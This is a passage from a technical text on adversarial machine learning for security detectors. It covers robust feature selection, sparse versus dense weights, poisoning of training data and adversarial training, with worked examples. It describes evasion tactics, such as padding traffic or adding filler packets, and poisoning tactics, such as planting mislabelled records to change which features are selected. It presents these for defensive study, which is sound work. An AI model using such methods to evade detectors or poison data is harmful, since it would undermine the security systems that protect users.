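Suppose malicious files contain many script keywords and legitimate files contain many page-layout keywords. A detector that counts layout keywords as evidence that a file is legitimate is easy to fool, because the attacker can add as many as he likes. If it relies on script keywords instead, the attacker has to remove some, which the rule forbids. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but leave for later work, a fast filter that would prefer features with low values in legitimate files, without training or attacking a model.

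The rule can misclassify features of network traffic. In the slow-attack detector, payload size is unsafe because ordinary downloads have large payloads and an intruder can pad his own. Idle time is also unsafe, even though it is high in the attack, because an intruder can lower it by adding a filler packet. A feature is unsafe if adding content can move it towards its normal value, and the threat model should record whether this is possible for each feature.

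### The cost of attacking every candidate

Building a set of 499 words out of 500 requires scoring about 125,000 candidate sets in each run. Zhang and colleagues scored each set with five-fold cross-validation, which trains five times, each time on four-fifths of the data, and tests on the rest. Each run therefore needs about 626,000 training rounds before any tuning of the SVM. Stopping at 100 words still requires scoring about 45,000 candidate sets.

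An ordinary wrapper has to do all this too, but the robust version must also simulate attacks on the spam emails. With about 1,250 of them in the training data, attacking each one once per candidate set means roughly 157 million simulated attacks per run. Each attack on a linear filter with yes-or-no features takes little more than sorting the weights, but a curved boundary requires a separate search for every example. Zhang and colleagues point out that selection usually happens offline, where running time matters less. It matters more if the team repeats the selection whenever attackers adopt a new technique.

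### Cheaper ways to score features

A quicker approach attacks the model once per round, drops the feature that the attack changed most, and retrains the model on the rest. McCarthy, Andriotis and colleagues tried this in *Feature Vulnerability and Robustness Assessment against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, using CICIDS2017 and a detector that separated benign traffic from distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a service from many machines. They attacked the detector with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts all the features at once in the direction that increases the model's loss.

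The original detector was 100% accurate without attack and 58.57% accurate under FGSM, not much better than guessing. Removing vulnerable features raised accuracy under FGSM to 78.63% with no loss on unaltered traffic. The results varied considerably between training rounds, with standard deviations of 15 and 8 points.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the ranking behind this result. Standard FGSM moves every feature up or down by the same amount, so differences between features may come from side effects such as clipping values at the ends of their range. McCarthy and colleagues also acknowledge that their attack could change features that must stay fixed, such as the destination port. The procedure could therefore discard a feature that no real attacker can change. McCarthy's later doctoral work switched to attacks that preserve the traffic's function.

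Accuracy and robustness sometimes improved together. Including the total time between the client's packets slightly improved accuracy under attack and forced the attack to make larger changes. The researchers think this is because very short gaps are typical of a DDoS flood.

Robusta, the last method in the SpamBase table, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The program starts with no features and adds one at a time from six ranked lists. Three lists rank features by ordinary measures of predictive power, and the other three combine those measures with a robustness score. The reward falls when the model makes mistakes on clean data or on data with random noise added. Adding noise takes much less computation than simulating an attack, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that links errors under noise to vulnerability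 to attack.

The robustness score uses *integrated gradients*, a way of dividing a change in a model's output among its inputs. It multiplies the change in each feature by the average gradient along the straight line from the original input to the attacked one. In a linear detector, this is the weight times the change. The shortest straight-line attack on the slow-attack detector lowers the detector's score by 1.0. Idle time and payload size account for 0.44 each, and the average gap for 0.11. Robusta would therefore rate the average gap as the most robust of the three.

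Wang and colleagues checked this score on images of handwritten digits. When they undid the attack on the 40 pixels with the highest attributions, about 90% of the attacked images became harmless. Undoing it on 40 random pixels worked for about 50% of the images, and undoing it on the pixels with the lowest attributions worked for none.

Robusta took between one and four hours on a single computer. It had the best accuracy under attack on all four datasets, by up to 22 points. The largest gain was on colour photographs, where half of the candidate features came from a network that had already been adversarially trained, so the program had robust features to find. On SpamBase, its filter misclassified almost a quarter of ordinary emails, so a limit like the 1% that Zhang and colleagues set would probably have ruled it out.

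*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* tested a method that uses adversarial examples to find and discard fragile features. The method kept less than 2% of the features and produced the most robust detector of any individual defence, but that detector caught less ordinary malware. Adversarial training stopped about 95% of attacks without reducing detection of ordinary malware.

Many newer selection methods still aim mainly at everyday performance. *Evaluation to Integration* (2026) describes a compact feature set for intrusion detection that produced 15–25% fewer false positives than rival methods at a similar speed. In a replay of 24 hours of alerts, this reduction saved analysts 2.5 to 3.7 hours a day.

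### Attacks built on a substitute model

An attack built on a substitute model is more likely to transfer to the real detector when the two models use overlapping features and give them similar importance, according to *Toward Realistic Adversarial Attacks in IDS* (2025). Similar architectures and data also help the attacker. If a team uses a standard method to pick the top features of a public dataset, an attacker can run the same method and get much the same list. Robust selection may produce a less predictable list, but the attacker could copy that procedure too.

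Attacks that transfer from one model to another are a practical threat, even when the models are of different kinds. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) created attacks on one neural network and tried them on other intrusion detectors. An ensemble of adversarially trained models cut the attacks' average success rate from 41% to 3%. Alatawi did not vary the features, so the result shows how training can reduce transfer but not how much feature selection would add.

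Another option is to train several models on different feature sets and let a random few of them decide each case, which makes the detector harder to copy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensemble Classifiers by Diversified Feature Selection* (2024) gets these sets from a single run of the G + λS procedure, which adds features one by one. It trains a separate SVM on the set at each stage. The ensemble was more robust on spam, malware and handwritten digits.

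*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) selects features without simulating attacks. It adds two scores for each feature. The first is higher when shuffling the feature's values lowers accuracy more, and the second is higher when adding a little noise changes accuracy less. An attack that probed the detector with repeated queries succeeded every time against a single SVM, 51% of the time against the paper's random ensemble without feature selection, and 32% of the time against the ensemble with it. The test used only 600 artificial examples with ten features, and the label depended only on the size of the numbers, so it is too simple to predict how the method would work on real traffic.

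### When the simulated attack is wrong

S is only as reliable as the simulated attack used to measure it. Suppose the team wrongly marks idle time and payload size as fixed in the slow-attack detector. The simulated intruder can then change only the average gap, which would have to fall by 1.0 from 0.8 to evade detection. This is impossible, so the detector appears unbeatable. But a real intruder could send the filler packet from the earlier six-packet example, which would halve idle time to 0.45 and reduce the average gap to about 0.67. If the average payload stayed the same, the detector's score would drop from 1.0 to about −0.03, and the attack would go undetected.

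The PDF experiment has this kind of weakness because its attacker could only add content, whereas EvadeML also deletes and swaps objects. Keywords that looked safe because the attacker could not remove them may not be safe against EvadeML.

S can also come out too low if the simulated attacker can make changes that no real one could, and the method may then reject features that are hard to fake in practice. For network traffic, *constraining adversarial attacks on network intrusion detection* found that realistic limits on feature values and the links between them greatly affected the success of white-box attacks. Such limits could have as large an effect on how hard a feature appears to fake.

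S can be misleading even when the attack is realistic. The gradient search may miss the smallest successful change, which makes the detector look harder to evade than it is. S is also an average, so it can hide easy evasions. If half of the malicious files need 19 changes and the other half need one, S is 10, the same as if every file needed 10. An attacker who can choose which file to send will pick one that needs a single change, so the team should look at the easiest evasions as well as the average.

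Zhang and colleagues recommend limiting simulated attacks to edits that people can make to real files, such as those made by existing tools for disguising malware. A smaller change that isn't on that list may still evade the classifier.

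## Deciding how many features to keep

Zhang and colleagues' selection method finds a good feature set of a given size, but the team using it still has to choose the size. A smaller set makes a detector faster and easier to understand. Researchers disagree about whether it also makes the detector easier to evade, largely because they measure the attacker's effort in different ways.

### Number of changes or share of features

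The case for keeping many features comes from spam filtering. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) used information gain to pick the top 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words, then trained a linear SVM and a logistic regression on each set. They used 10,000 emails for training and the next 10,000 for testing. All eight filters did about equally well on unaltered email.

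A simulated spammer with full knowledge of each filter then added or disguised words, starting with those that had the largest weights. The logistic regression with 20,000 words held up best at every attack strength. But changing 30 to 50 words was enough to get every spam email past any of the filters. This is one of the studies behind Zhang and colleagues' warning about small feature sets.

Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, replied that the comparison was unfair. Five changed words are half the input of a ten-word filter but a tiny part of the input of a 20,000-word filter. They therefore divided the smallest successful change by the largest possible one. If f features each run from 0 to 1, the largest possible change is f in L1, √f in L2 and 1 in L∞, which gives

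normalised distance = smallest successful change / f^(1/p)

The experiments used logistic regression with a lasso penalty, strengthened step by step to leave fewer features. One task was to tell 7s from 9s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image. Going from 784 pixels to 10 multiplied the normalised distance by 4 for L1 attacks, 7 for L2 and 10 for L∞. Without normalisation, the L1 distance fell to about a third of its original value.

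The two L1 figures are inconsistent. If the distance falls to a third and the number of pixels falls from 784 to 10, Bao and colleagues' formula gives a normalised distance about 26 times as large, not 4 times, though it rises either way. Normalisation doesn't affect the L∞ result, because the divisor is always 1, so an attacker who shifted every pixel slightly did need a shift ten times as large against the small model.

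Bao and colleagues also averaged the three normalised distances into a security score and compared it with the accuracy lost.

| Task | Features kept | Security score, compared with full model | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 of 784 | About 2 times | About 1.5% |
| MNIST | 10 of 784 | 5 times | About 4.5% |
| Ransomware | 50 of 232 | 2 times | Very little |
| Ransomware | 10 of 232 | About 3.5 times | About 6% |
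| PDF malware | 10 of 114 | About 1.7 times | 0.3% |

The PDF detector lost almost no accuracy, but a 6% loss would be hard to accept in a working ransomware detector. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the small model missed more ransomware or raised more false alarms.

They also argue that attacks on small models are easier to spot. They compared attacked inputs with genuine ones using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how different two sets of examples are, and found that the difference grew as they removed features. However, the difference between two sets of genuine inputs grew at about the same rate, so attacked inputs did not stand out any more clearly from normal variation. This is weak evidence that a detection test would work better on a small model.

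A proportion is also a poor measure of effort for many attackers. A spammer who has to disguise two words does less work than one who has to disguise five, however many words the filter uses.

### A worked example

Suppose two detectors flag any file that scores 5.5 or more. The dense detector has ten features, each with a weight of 1. The sparse detector has three, each with a weight of 3.33. A malicious file has every feature, so it scores 10 on both.

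The attacker has to remove five features, or 50% of the total, to evade the dense detector. Removing one feature from the sparse detector leaves a score of 6.67, so he has to remove two, or 67% of the total. The dense detector is therefore harder to evade by number of features removed, but easier by proportion.

Now suppose the features can take any value from 0 to 1, and the training data contains ten more features unrelated to malware. Training still gives each a weight of −0.2 because of chance patterns in the data. The malicious file has none of these features, so its score stays at 10, but the attacker can add them. The table shows the smallest change that brings the score down to 5.5.

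| Detector | Whole features changed | Share of features | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 2 of 3 | 67% | 1.35 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Dense | 5 of 10 | 50% | 4.50 | 1.42 | 0.45 |
| Dense with ten irrelevant features | 5 of 20 | 25% | 4.50 | 1.40 | 0.375 |

The irrelevant features help an attacker who shifts every feature slightly, because he now needs a shift of only 0.375 instead of 0.45, but not one who changes whole features, because he still has to remove five. Those five are now 25% of the features instead of 50%, so the detector looks half as robust against the same attack. Normalising by the number of features can therefore exaggerate the benefit of removing irrelevant ones.

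Bao and colleagues use 20 artificial points with two features to show how irrelevant features acquire weight. Only one of the features differs between the classes. An SVM trained on both features tilted its boundary to fit random variation in the irrelevant one. An SVM trained on the relevant feature alone came much closer to the best possible boundary.

### How the weights limit an attack

Both sides of the dispute follow from the same property of linear detectors. Suppose an attacker changes the input x by δ, and the size of δ in the Lp measure is at most ε. The score changes by w·δ, and the largest drop he can cause is

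ε‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The quantity ‖w‖q is the *dual norm* of the weights. It is the largest absolute weight for an L1 budget, the length of the weight vector for L2, and the sum of the absolute weights for L∞. These same quantities determine the smallest changes to the slow attack.

An SVM uses the *hinge loss*, max(0, 1 − y·g(x)), where g(x) is the score minus the threshold and y is +1 for malicious examples and −1 for benign ones. The product y·g(x) is the *margin*. It is positive when the model is right, and the loss is zero once it reaches 1. Because the attacker can reduce the margin by at most ε‖w‖q, the worst-case loss is

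max(0, 1 − (y·g(x) − ε‖w‖q))

This is the ordinary loss with the margin reduced by ε times the dual norm. In the worked example, the malicious file has a margin of 4.5 on both detectors. An L1 budget of 1 reduces it to 3.5 on the dense detector and 1.17 on the sparse one. An L∞ budget of 0.1 reduces it to 4.5 − 1.0 = 3.5 on both. On the dense detector with irrelevant features, the same L∞ budget reduces it to 3.3.

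In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) used this step to prove a related result about training. They let an adversary change any of the training examples, as long as the sizes of the changes add up to at most c. If no linear model separates the two classes perfectly, the worst-case total loss is the ordinary total plus c‖w‖q. The penalty is simply added because the adversary does the most damage by making the entire change to an example that the model already gets wrong, where every further change increases the loss.

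The penalty on weights that most teams use to stop a model from fitting chance patterns therefore also protects against a particular kind of change.

| Changes the attacker finds easiest | Budget | What the defender should keep small | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large changes to a few features | L1 | Largest weight | Many features with even weights |
| Moderate changes to many features | L2 | Length of the weight vector (the standard SVM penalty) | Many features with few zero weights |
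| Small changes to every feature | L∞ | Sum of the weights (the lasso penalty) | Few features |

The shared budget suits random noise better than evasion. Xu and colleagues consider a separate budget for each example too conservative, because it allows worst-case changes to every example at once. But an evasion attacker can alter every malicious input, so a separate budget ε for each input is closer to the real threat. Adversarial training of a linear model uses separate budgets.

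### Tests of the two kinds of attack

Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, compared SVMs with different penalties on spam and PDF malware, where the attacker wants to change as few words or keywords as possible. As the theory predicts, the SVM that penalised its largest weight held up best. They also proposed a compromise, the *octagonal* penalty:

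(1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞

Lowering ρ in the octagonal SVM reduces the number of features, and raising it makes the weights more even. This SVM was reasonably secure with far fewer non-zero weights. On a handwritten digit, the standard SVM did better against L2 changes, while the octagonal SVM and the SVM that penalised its largest weight did better against L1 changes.

Evidence for small feature sets comes mainly from attacks that shift many features slightly. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the effect of L∞ attacks on MNIST by making each image sparse before passing it to a linear classifier. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) tested about 2,200 configurations of neural networks for intrusion detection, with between 12 and 123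 features. With the same limit on how much each feature could change, attacks generally succeeded more often against networks with more features.

In several configurations, however, attacks succeeded more often against models with 12 features than against those with 30. The researchers suggest that with so few features, any successful change has to alter an important one. The 12-feature models also had a recall of only about 95% on unattacked traffic, compared with at least 99.9% for the 30-feature models. All the attacks edited feature values directly, so the results may not hold for attackers who have to send real packets.

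The link between weights and robustness is exact only for linear models. Meymani and Razavi-Far found that all four of their reduction methods limited an SVM's loss of accuracy when they added the same number to every feature, but none consistently helped a random forest across the attacks they tried.

### Even weights on Android malware

In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) built Sec-SVM by requiring every weight in the SVM used by DREBIN, an Android malware detector, to stay between a lower and an upper limit. This has much the same effect as penalising the largest weight. They chose the limits by testing detection with and without simulated attacks.

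Even this dense model used only 10,000 of the more than a million features that DREBIN extracted from the apps. The researchers kept the features whose frequency differed most between malware and benign apps, with no significant loss of accuracy.

With both detectors set to a 1% false positive rate, an attacker with full knowledge of the detector had to change two features to cut the ordinary SVM's detection rate to 60%, and 15 to do the same to Sec-SVM. The researchers call this about a tenfold improvement, although 15 divided by 2 is 7.5. The largest weight averaged 2.5 in the ordinary SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM, so changing a single feature could do much less damage. When there was no attack, Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware than the ordinary SVM.

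The two limits can also differ. Sec-SVM gave larger weights to features common in malware than to those common in benign apps, so the simulated attacker mostly removed features instead of adding them. Removing code from a working app is harder than adding it, because one mistake can stop the app from running. The attacker could not remove features from the app's manifest, the file that declares its components and permissions, but a detector that used only these features caught significantly less ordinary malware.

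Sec-SVM's advantage depends on the attacker having to change each feature separately. The code that Pierazzi and colleagues copied from harmless apps could add several features at once, so the extra changes took little effort. *More Is Never Less* (2026) also tested Sec-SVM and other Android detectors against an attack that only adds features. The attack never succeeded against detectors with a monotonic design, but it succeeded at least 95.7% of the time against all but one of the others.

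### Weight evenness as a shortcut

If even weights make a linear detector harder to evade, a team might hope to measure evenness instead of simulating attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested a common measure of it. Sort the d weights from largest to smallest, ignoring their signs, and let C_k be the share of the total that the k largest hold. Then

E = 2/(d − 1) × (d − (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_d))

E is 1 when all the weights are equal and 0 when only one weight is nonzero. The slow-attack detector has weights of 2, 2 and 1, so the cumulative shares are 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, and E is 0.8.

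Zhang and colleagues trained 200 linear classifiers and found almost no correlation between how even a classifier's weights were and how hard it was to evade. They suggest that evenness fails to predict this because it depends only on the weights, not on the data. The dense detector from the worked example weights its ten features equally, but a malicious file with six of them gets through after one is removed, while a file with all ten needs five removed.

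This doesn't contradict the Sec-SVM result. Sec-SVM cut the largest weight to a fifth of its former size, whereas the 200 classifiers may have differed much less from one another.

Evenness also doesn't reflect the direction in which an attacker can change features. In the PDF experiment by Demontis, Russu and colleagues, the octagonal SVM had less even weights than the standard SVM but was more secure. The attacker could only add keywords, and so could exploit only the negative weights, but evenness was calculated from all the weights.

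### A rule for choosing

The team should first remove irrelevant features and those an attacker can easily fake, because which features are kept can matter more than how many. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, every malicious file evaded a nearest-neighbour detector that used a large standard feature set. The same kind of detector resisted 93.5% of attacks when it used hand-picked features, though smaller sets also gave it less information for detecting ordinary malware. Bao and colleagues suggest removing only the features that indicate benign behaviour if the attacker can only add content.

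The next step depends on what the threat model says about cost:

- If the attacker pays for each feature he changes, as with words in spam, keep more features and limit the largest weight.
- If he can shift many features slightly at little cost, keep fewer features and limit the sum of the weights.
- If both attacks are plausible, try the octagonal penalty and test it against both.

The team should then train the detector on feature sets of several sizes, adjust each version to the same false positive rate, and simulate the attack on each. It should choose the smallest set that meets its requirements for ordinary detection and resistance to evasion.

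Where possible, hardness should be measured by the number of real edits an attacker must make, not by the number or proportion of features that change. In the slow attack, for example, the intruder changes two of the detector's three features by sending one filler packet.

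## Protecting feature selection from poisoned data

Every selection method described so far learns from examples, so an attacker who tampers with the examples can influence which features the team keeps, even without access to the finished detector. If the team keeps a feature that the attacker can easily change, he can evade the detector later.

Attackers can often reach training data easily. In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) point out that shared spam filters retrain on emails labelled by users, who can include spammers. Researchers also collect malware with honeypots, machines deliberately left vulnerable, so attackers decide which samples the honeypots receive.

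### How five records can change the choice

Suppose the team behind the slow-attack detector ranks features by the difference between their averages in attack and benign traffic. The team's archive holds 50 attack flows and 50 benign flows. An intruder with access to the archive adds five fake records labelled benign, each with a server gap of 1 and an idle time of 0.

| Feature | Attack average | Benign average | Difference | Benign average after poisoning | Difference after poisoning |
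|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between server's packets | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Longest idle time | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

The fake records make up 4.8% of the archive, and they reverse the feature ranking. The team now prefers idle time, which the intruder can shorten by sending a filler packet.

This attack promotes one particular feature. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) also describes attacks that remove a relevant feature, and untargeted versions that aim to get any wrong feature selected. However, an attacker may not be able to choose the labels. If antivirus software labels the files the honeypot collects, the attacker has to build files that the software will label the way he wants.

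### The 2015 attack on lasso, ridge and elastic net

Xiao and colleagues tested three embedded selection methods: the lasso, ridge regression and the elastic net. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights, which shrinks them but rarely removes any, and the elastic net combines this penalty with the lasso's. For each method, the researchers kept the k features with the largest weights.

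Their simulated attacker wanted the highest possible error. He started with a few labelled files and improved them one at a time:

1. Run the selection method on the training data with the poisoned files included.
2. Calculate how a small change to one poisoned file would affect the model's loss on clean data.
3. Change the file in the direction that increases this loss most.
4. Move on to the next file, and continue until the loss stops rising.

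Step 2 is difficult because changing a file also changes the weights the method learns. The researchers assumed that the weights stay optimal as the file changes, which reduces the problem to a set of linear equations.

The features were counts of 114 keywords in PDF files, capped at 20 per keyword. Each of five runs had 300 training files and 5,000 test files, and the attacker could add up to 75 files, or 20% of the enlarged training set. With 75 added files, the lasso's error rose from 2% to 20%, and the errors of the other two methods rose slightly less. Copying random training files and flipping their labels did much less damage. An attacker who had only similar data did about as well as one who had the real training set.

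The effect on the chosen features appeared much sooner. To measure it, one needs a score for how similar two feature sets are. The simplest is the *Jaccard score*, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The sets {A, B, C, D} and {A, B, E, F} share two of six features, so they score 2/6 = 0.33. A score of 1 means the sets are identical.

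Jaccard doesn't allow for chance. Two random sets of four features will overlap a lot if there are only six to choose from, and hardly at all if there are 100. Xiao and colleagues therefore used Kuncheva's index, which is zero when the overlap is what chance would produce:

I(A, B) = (r·d − k²) / (k(d − k))

Here d is the number of available features, k is the size of each set and r is the number of features the sets share. The two sets above score −0.5 if there are six available features and 0.48 if there are 100. Two sets of 30 keywords chosen from 114 score 0.55 if they share 20 keywords and almost zero if they share eight.

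Xiao and colleagues compared the features each method chose with and without poisoning. With less than 5% of the training samples poisoned (at most 15 files), the lasso's choices were almost random by this measure. The elastic net also deteriorated quickly. Ridge held up better, and the researchers suggest this is because it spreads its weight over more features, so each training file has less influence on the ranking. The lasso is considered robust because it resists random noise, but an attacker uses all the poisoned files to push in a chosen direction.

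The 5% figure comes from small training sets, with fewer than three files per feature. Xiao and colleagues left the effect of the ratio of files to features to later work. In a collection of 100,000 files, the same share would require more than 5,000 poisoned files.

### Newer poisoning studies

Recent work has mostly measured damage to the finished model. Meymani and Razavi-Far flipped 5% or 15% of the labels in their malware data, choosing examples near an SVM's decision boundary. They also planted a *backdoor*, a hidden pattern that triggers a chosen answer, by slightly raising the value of every second feature in 20% of the training examples and changing those examples' labels. All four feature-reduction methods limited the SVM's loss of accuracy. They made little difference to a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour classifier, and selection by information gain made a random forest lose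 more accuracy. Meymani and Razavi-Far did not record whether the poisoning changed which features the methods chose, so their study does not confirm or update the 2015 result.

Attacks on ridge regression have also improved. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (2025) presents an algorithm that does more damage than earlier ones when some features are categorical, such as the name of a network protocol. Ridge's better results in 2015 are therefore a weak reason to rely on it.

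### Record where the data came from

The first safeguard is to record each example's source, its collection date, who or what labeled it, and a checksum that reveals later edits. The team can then repeat feature selection, leaving out one source at a time. If a feature is selected only when a particular source is included, someone should examine that source.

This check can also catch accidental bias in the data. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) trained the Android detector DREBIN on harmless apps from Google Play and malware from Chinese app stores. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address play.google.com. The detector had partly learned to recognise the store. A malware author can add that address to any app. Recall was 96% on this data, but 85% when the malware also came from Google Play.

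Several sources may still share one weakness. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González et al., 2026) notes that industrial sensors often come from a few suppliers, so an attacker who can compromise one device can compromise many with little extra effort. Leaving out all of one supplier's sensors at a time might reveal this shared weakness, which leaving out individual sensors would not.

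Tabular foundation models also need this protection after release, because they use a set of labelled examples each time they make a prediction. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which tested them on network intrusion data, recommends treating those examples as security-sensitive and checking their origin and labels.

### Remove outliers

The next step is to look for examples that don't fit. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) lists methods that measure an example's distance from the others or its effect on the model's gradients, and methods that compare the data with a small trusted set.

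Cleaning works well against careless errors. Arp and colleagues randomly flipped 9.7% of the labels in DREBIN's training data, and an existing cleaning method found 84% of them while wrongly flagging only 0.2% of the correct labels. A deliberate attacker can make poisoned examples much harder to find. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues simulated an attacker who balances damage against the risk of detection by placing poisoned points about as far from the regression line as genuine points usually lie. Each point then does less harm, so the attacker needs more of them, but a filter that looks for extreme values finds few of them.

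Unusual examples may be the ones a detector most needs, such as the first few cases of a new attack. The team should review the examples the filter flags before deleting them, especially if removing them changes the selected features.

### Keep the features that recur

The earlier SpamBase comparison included *stability selection*, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) introduced. A typical version runs the lasso or a similar method on 100 subsamples, each containing half the examples, and keeps the features that the method picks in at least a set share of the runs, usually between 60% and 90%.

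Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved a limit on the expected number of irrelevant features that get through, V:

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

Here p is the number of available features, q the average number that each run selects, and π the required share of runs. With 114 keywords, ten selected per run and a 90% threshold, the limit is 100 / (0.8 × 114), or about 1.1 irrelevant features.

*Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) explains that the proof assumes, in effect, that every irrelevant feature has the same chance of selection. A poisoning attack that promotes one chosen feature breaks this assumption, so the limit no longer holds.

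Malware detectors are now promoted for their stability. *CAFE-GB* (Haneef K, Singh and Kumar S D, 2026) splits the training data into overlapping chunks of 15,000 examples and trains a gradient-boosting model, a sequence of small decision trees, on each. It then adds up each feature's importance across the chunks and keeps the 100 features with the highest totals.

| Dataset | Features available | Jaccard score of the top 100 | LightGBM accuracy, all features | LightGBM accuracy, top 100 |
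|---|---|---|---|---|
| BODMAS (Windows) | 2,381 | 0.992 | 99.77% | 99.72% |
| CIC-AndMal2020 (Android) | 9,503 | 0.948 | 97.95% | 97.91% |

A Jaccard score of 0.948 means that two sets of 100 features have about 97 in common. Haneef K and colleagues say that stability peaks at 100 features on both datasets, but on the Android data a set of 50 scored higher, at 0.973. Their scores compare runs with different random seeds, and they did not test any attack. Adding up importance scores across chunks gives full weight to an extreme score from a poisoned chunk, so a median might be safer.

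### A stable choice can still be unsafe

Random subsamples of poisoned data are usually poisoned too. With 15 poisoned files among 315, the chance that a random half contains none of them is less than one in 30,000. A typical half contains seven or eight, about the same share as the full set. Stability selection keeps features that recur across subsamples, so it can keep the attacker's feature.

Werner (2021), in *Trimming Stability Selection increases variable selection robustness*, proposes counting only the runs whose models fit their own subsample best, on the theory that heavily contaminated subsamples fit badly. The method is more likely to work when there are very few bad examples. With three, about one in eight random halves of the data contains none. Werner recommends the method when contamination is likely to be low but not zero. Poisoned points close to the genuine data may not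 worsen the fit enough for the method to work.

A stable feature may be easy to fake even when the training data is clean, as the spam test by Wang and colleagues showed when stable selection performed poorly. They explain that the underlying selection method does not measure how easily an attacker can change a feature, so repeating it does not help.

One response is to simulate attacks during feature selection. In *Adversarial LassoNet*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a feature-selecting neural network on both the original inputs and copies shifted in the most damaging direction. On digits whose colour is a misleading clue to the answer, this made the chosen features 6.3% more reproducible. They did not test the method on poisoned training data.

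### Use regression that tolerates bad rows

Ordinary regression squares each error, so one extreme row can move the whole fit. *Huber regression* squares small errors, but its penalty grows only linearly for large ones. With the threshold between small and large errors set at 1, an error of 10 adds a penalty of 9.5, instead of 50 under the usual half-squared error. *Trimmed regression* fits the data, keeps the rows with the smallest errors, fits again to those rows and repeats. Sparse least trimmed squares adds the lasso penalty, so it also selects features.

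The lasso can also be protected more directly. It depends on how strongly each feature varies with the label, which it calculates by multiplying the two in every row and adding the products. A trimmed version drops the largest products before adding the rest. *RobustLDS* (2026) cites work showing that, with this change, the lasso and similar methods recover the true weights with only a small error even when both features and labels are corrupted.

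These guarantees depend on assumptions an attacker may violate. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested Huber regression, a trimming method called TRIM and an outlier filter called SEVER on four datasets, including loan rates and heart disease. When the attacker prioritised staying hidden, most of the defended linear models predicted worse than a model with no defence. When enough poisoned points lie close to genuine ones, the defences start to discard good data. Most defences of this kind also require the share of poisoned data as an input, which a real team doesn't know.

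Their alternative, BayesClean, estimates a range of uncertainty around each of the model's predictions and rejects points that fall too far outside it. It doesn't need an estimate of what share of the data is poisoned, and it did better than the others when the poisoned points were numerous and well hidden. These tests measured prediction error, so they don't show whether BayesClean would also protect feature selection.

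Methods that discard rows work poorly when corrupted values are spread across columns. If a random 1% of the values in a table of 83 flow features are wrong, about 57% of the rows contain at least one error. A tampered clock could affect the timing features in every row, which calls for checking the clock rather than discarding rows.

### Split off the test data first

Any of these selections can look better than it is if the team makes the common mistake of selecting features on the whole dataset before dividing it into training and test data. Because the test examples helped choose the features, testing on them no longer shows how the detector will perform on new examples. Arp and colleagues class this as *data snooping*. They found some form of snooping at least partly present in 73% of 30 papers from leading security conferences, though they did not measure how much selecting features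 on the full dataset inflates results.

The effect can be large. If a team has 20 files, half of them malicious, and 1,000 yes-or-no features set by coin tosses, none of the features is related to malware, yet about six will match the labels of at least 16 files by luck. If the team picks one of these, trains on ten random files and tests on the other ten, it can expect at least 80% accuracy. If it selects the feature using only the training files, the expected accuracy is 50%, the correct figure for random features.

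To avoid this, the team should set the test data aside as soon as it is collected and not use it until the final evaluation. The team must use only the training data for every step that learns from data, including rescaling, outlier removal, stability selection and choosing how many features to keep. In cross-validation, it must repeat these steps within each training fold. Meymani and Razavi-Far did this, then refitted the chosen method on the full training set before using the test set once.

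The team should also split the data by date, because a random split lets them select features using malware that appeared after some of the test files. CAFE-GB was tested on a random split of Windows malware collected in 2019 and 2020, so its accuracy may not hold for later malware.

Arp and colleagues also warn against removing examples with uncertain labels from the test data, since the detector will encounter difficult cases in use. Poisoned records are a different problem, because if the team splits the archive at random, the test data will also contain them and may make the features the attacker promoted look useful. Some of the test data should therefore come from a source the attacker could not have reached.

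## Training neural and linear models on simulated attacks

After choosing the features and checking the data, the team trains the model. Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the examples as recorded, while adversarial training lowers the loss on the most damaging version of each example that an attacker could produce within the attack budget.

### A minimum over a maximum

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Aleksander Madry and colleagues wrote this aim as a min–max problem:

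min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, δ the attacker's change to the input x, ε the budget, L the loss and E the average over the training examples. The inner maximum is the attacker's best move against the current model, and the outer minimum is the defender's best choice of weights given that move.

No simple formula gives the worst change for a neural network, so Madry and colleagues searched for it with PGD. One training step goes like this:

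1. Take a batch of examples, say 64.
2. Move each example to a random point within the budget.
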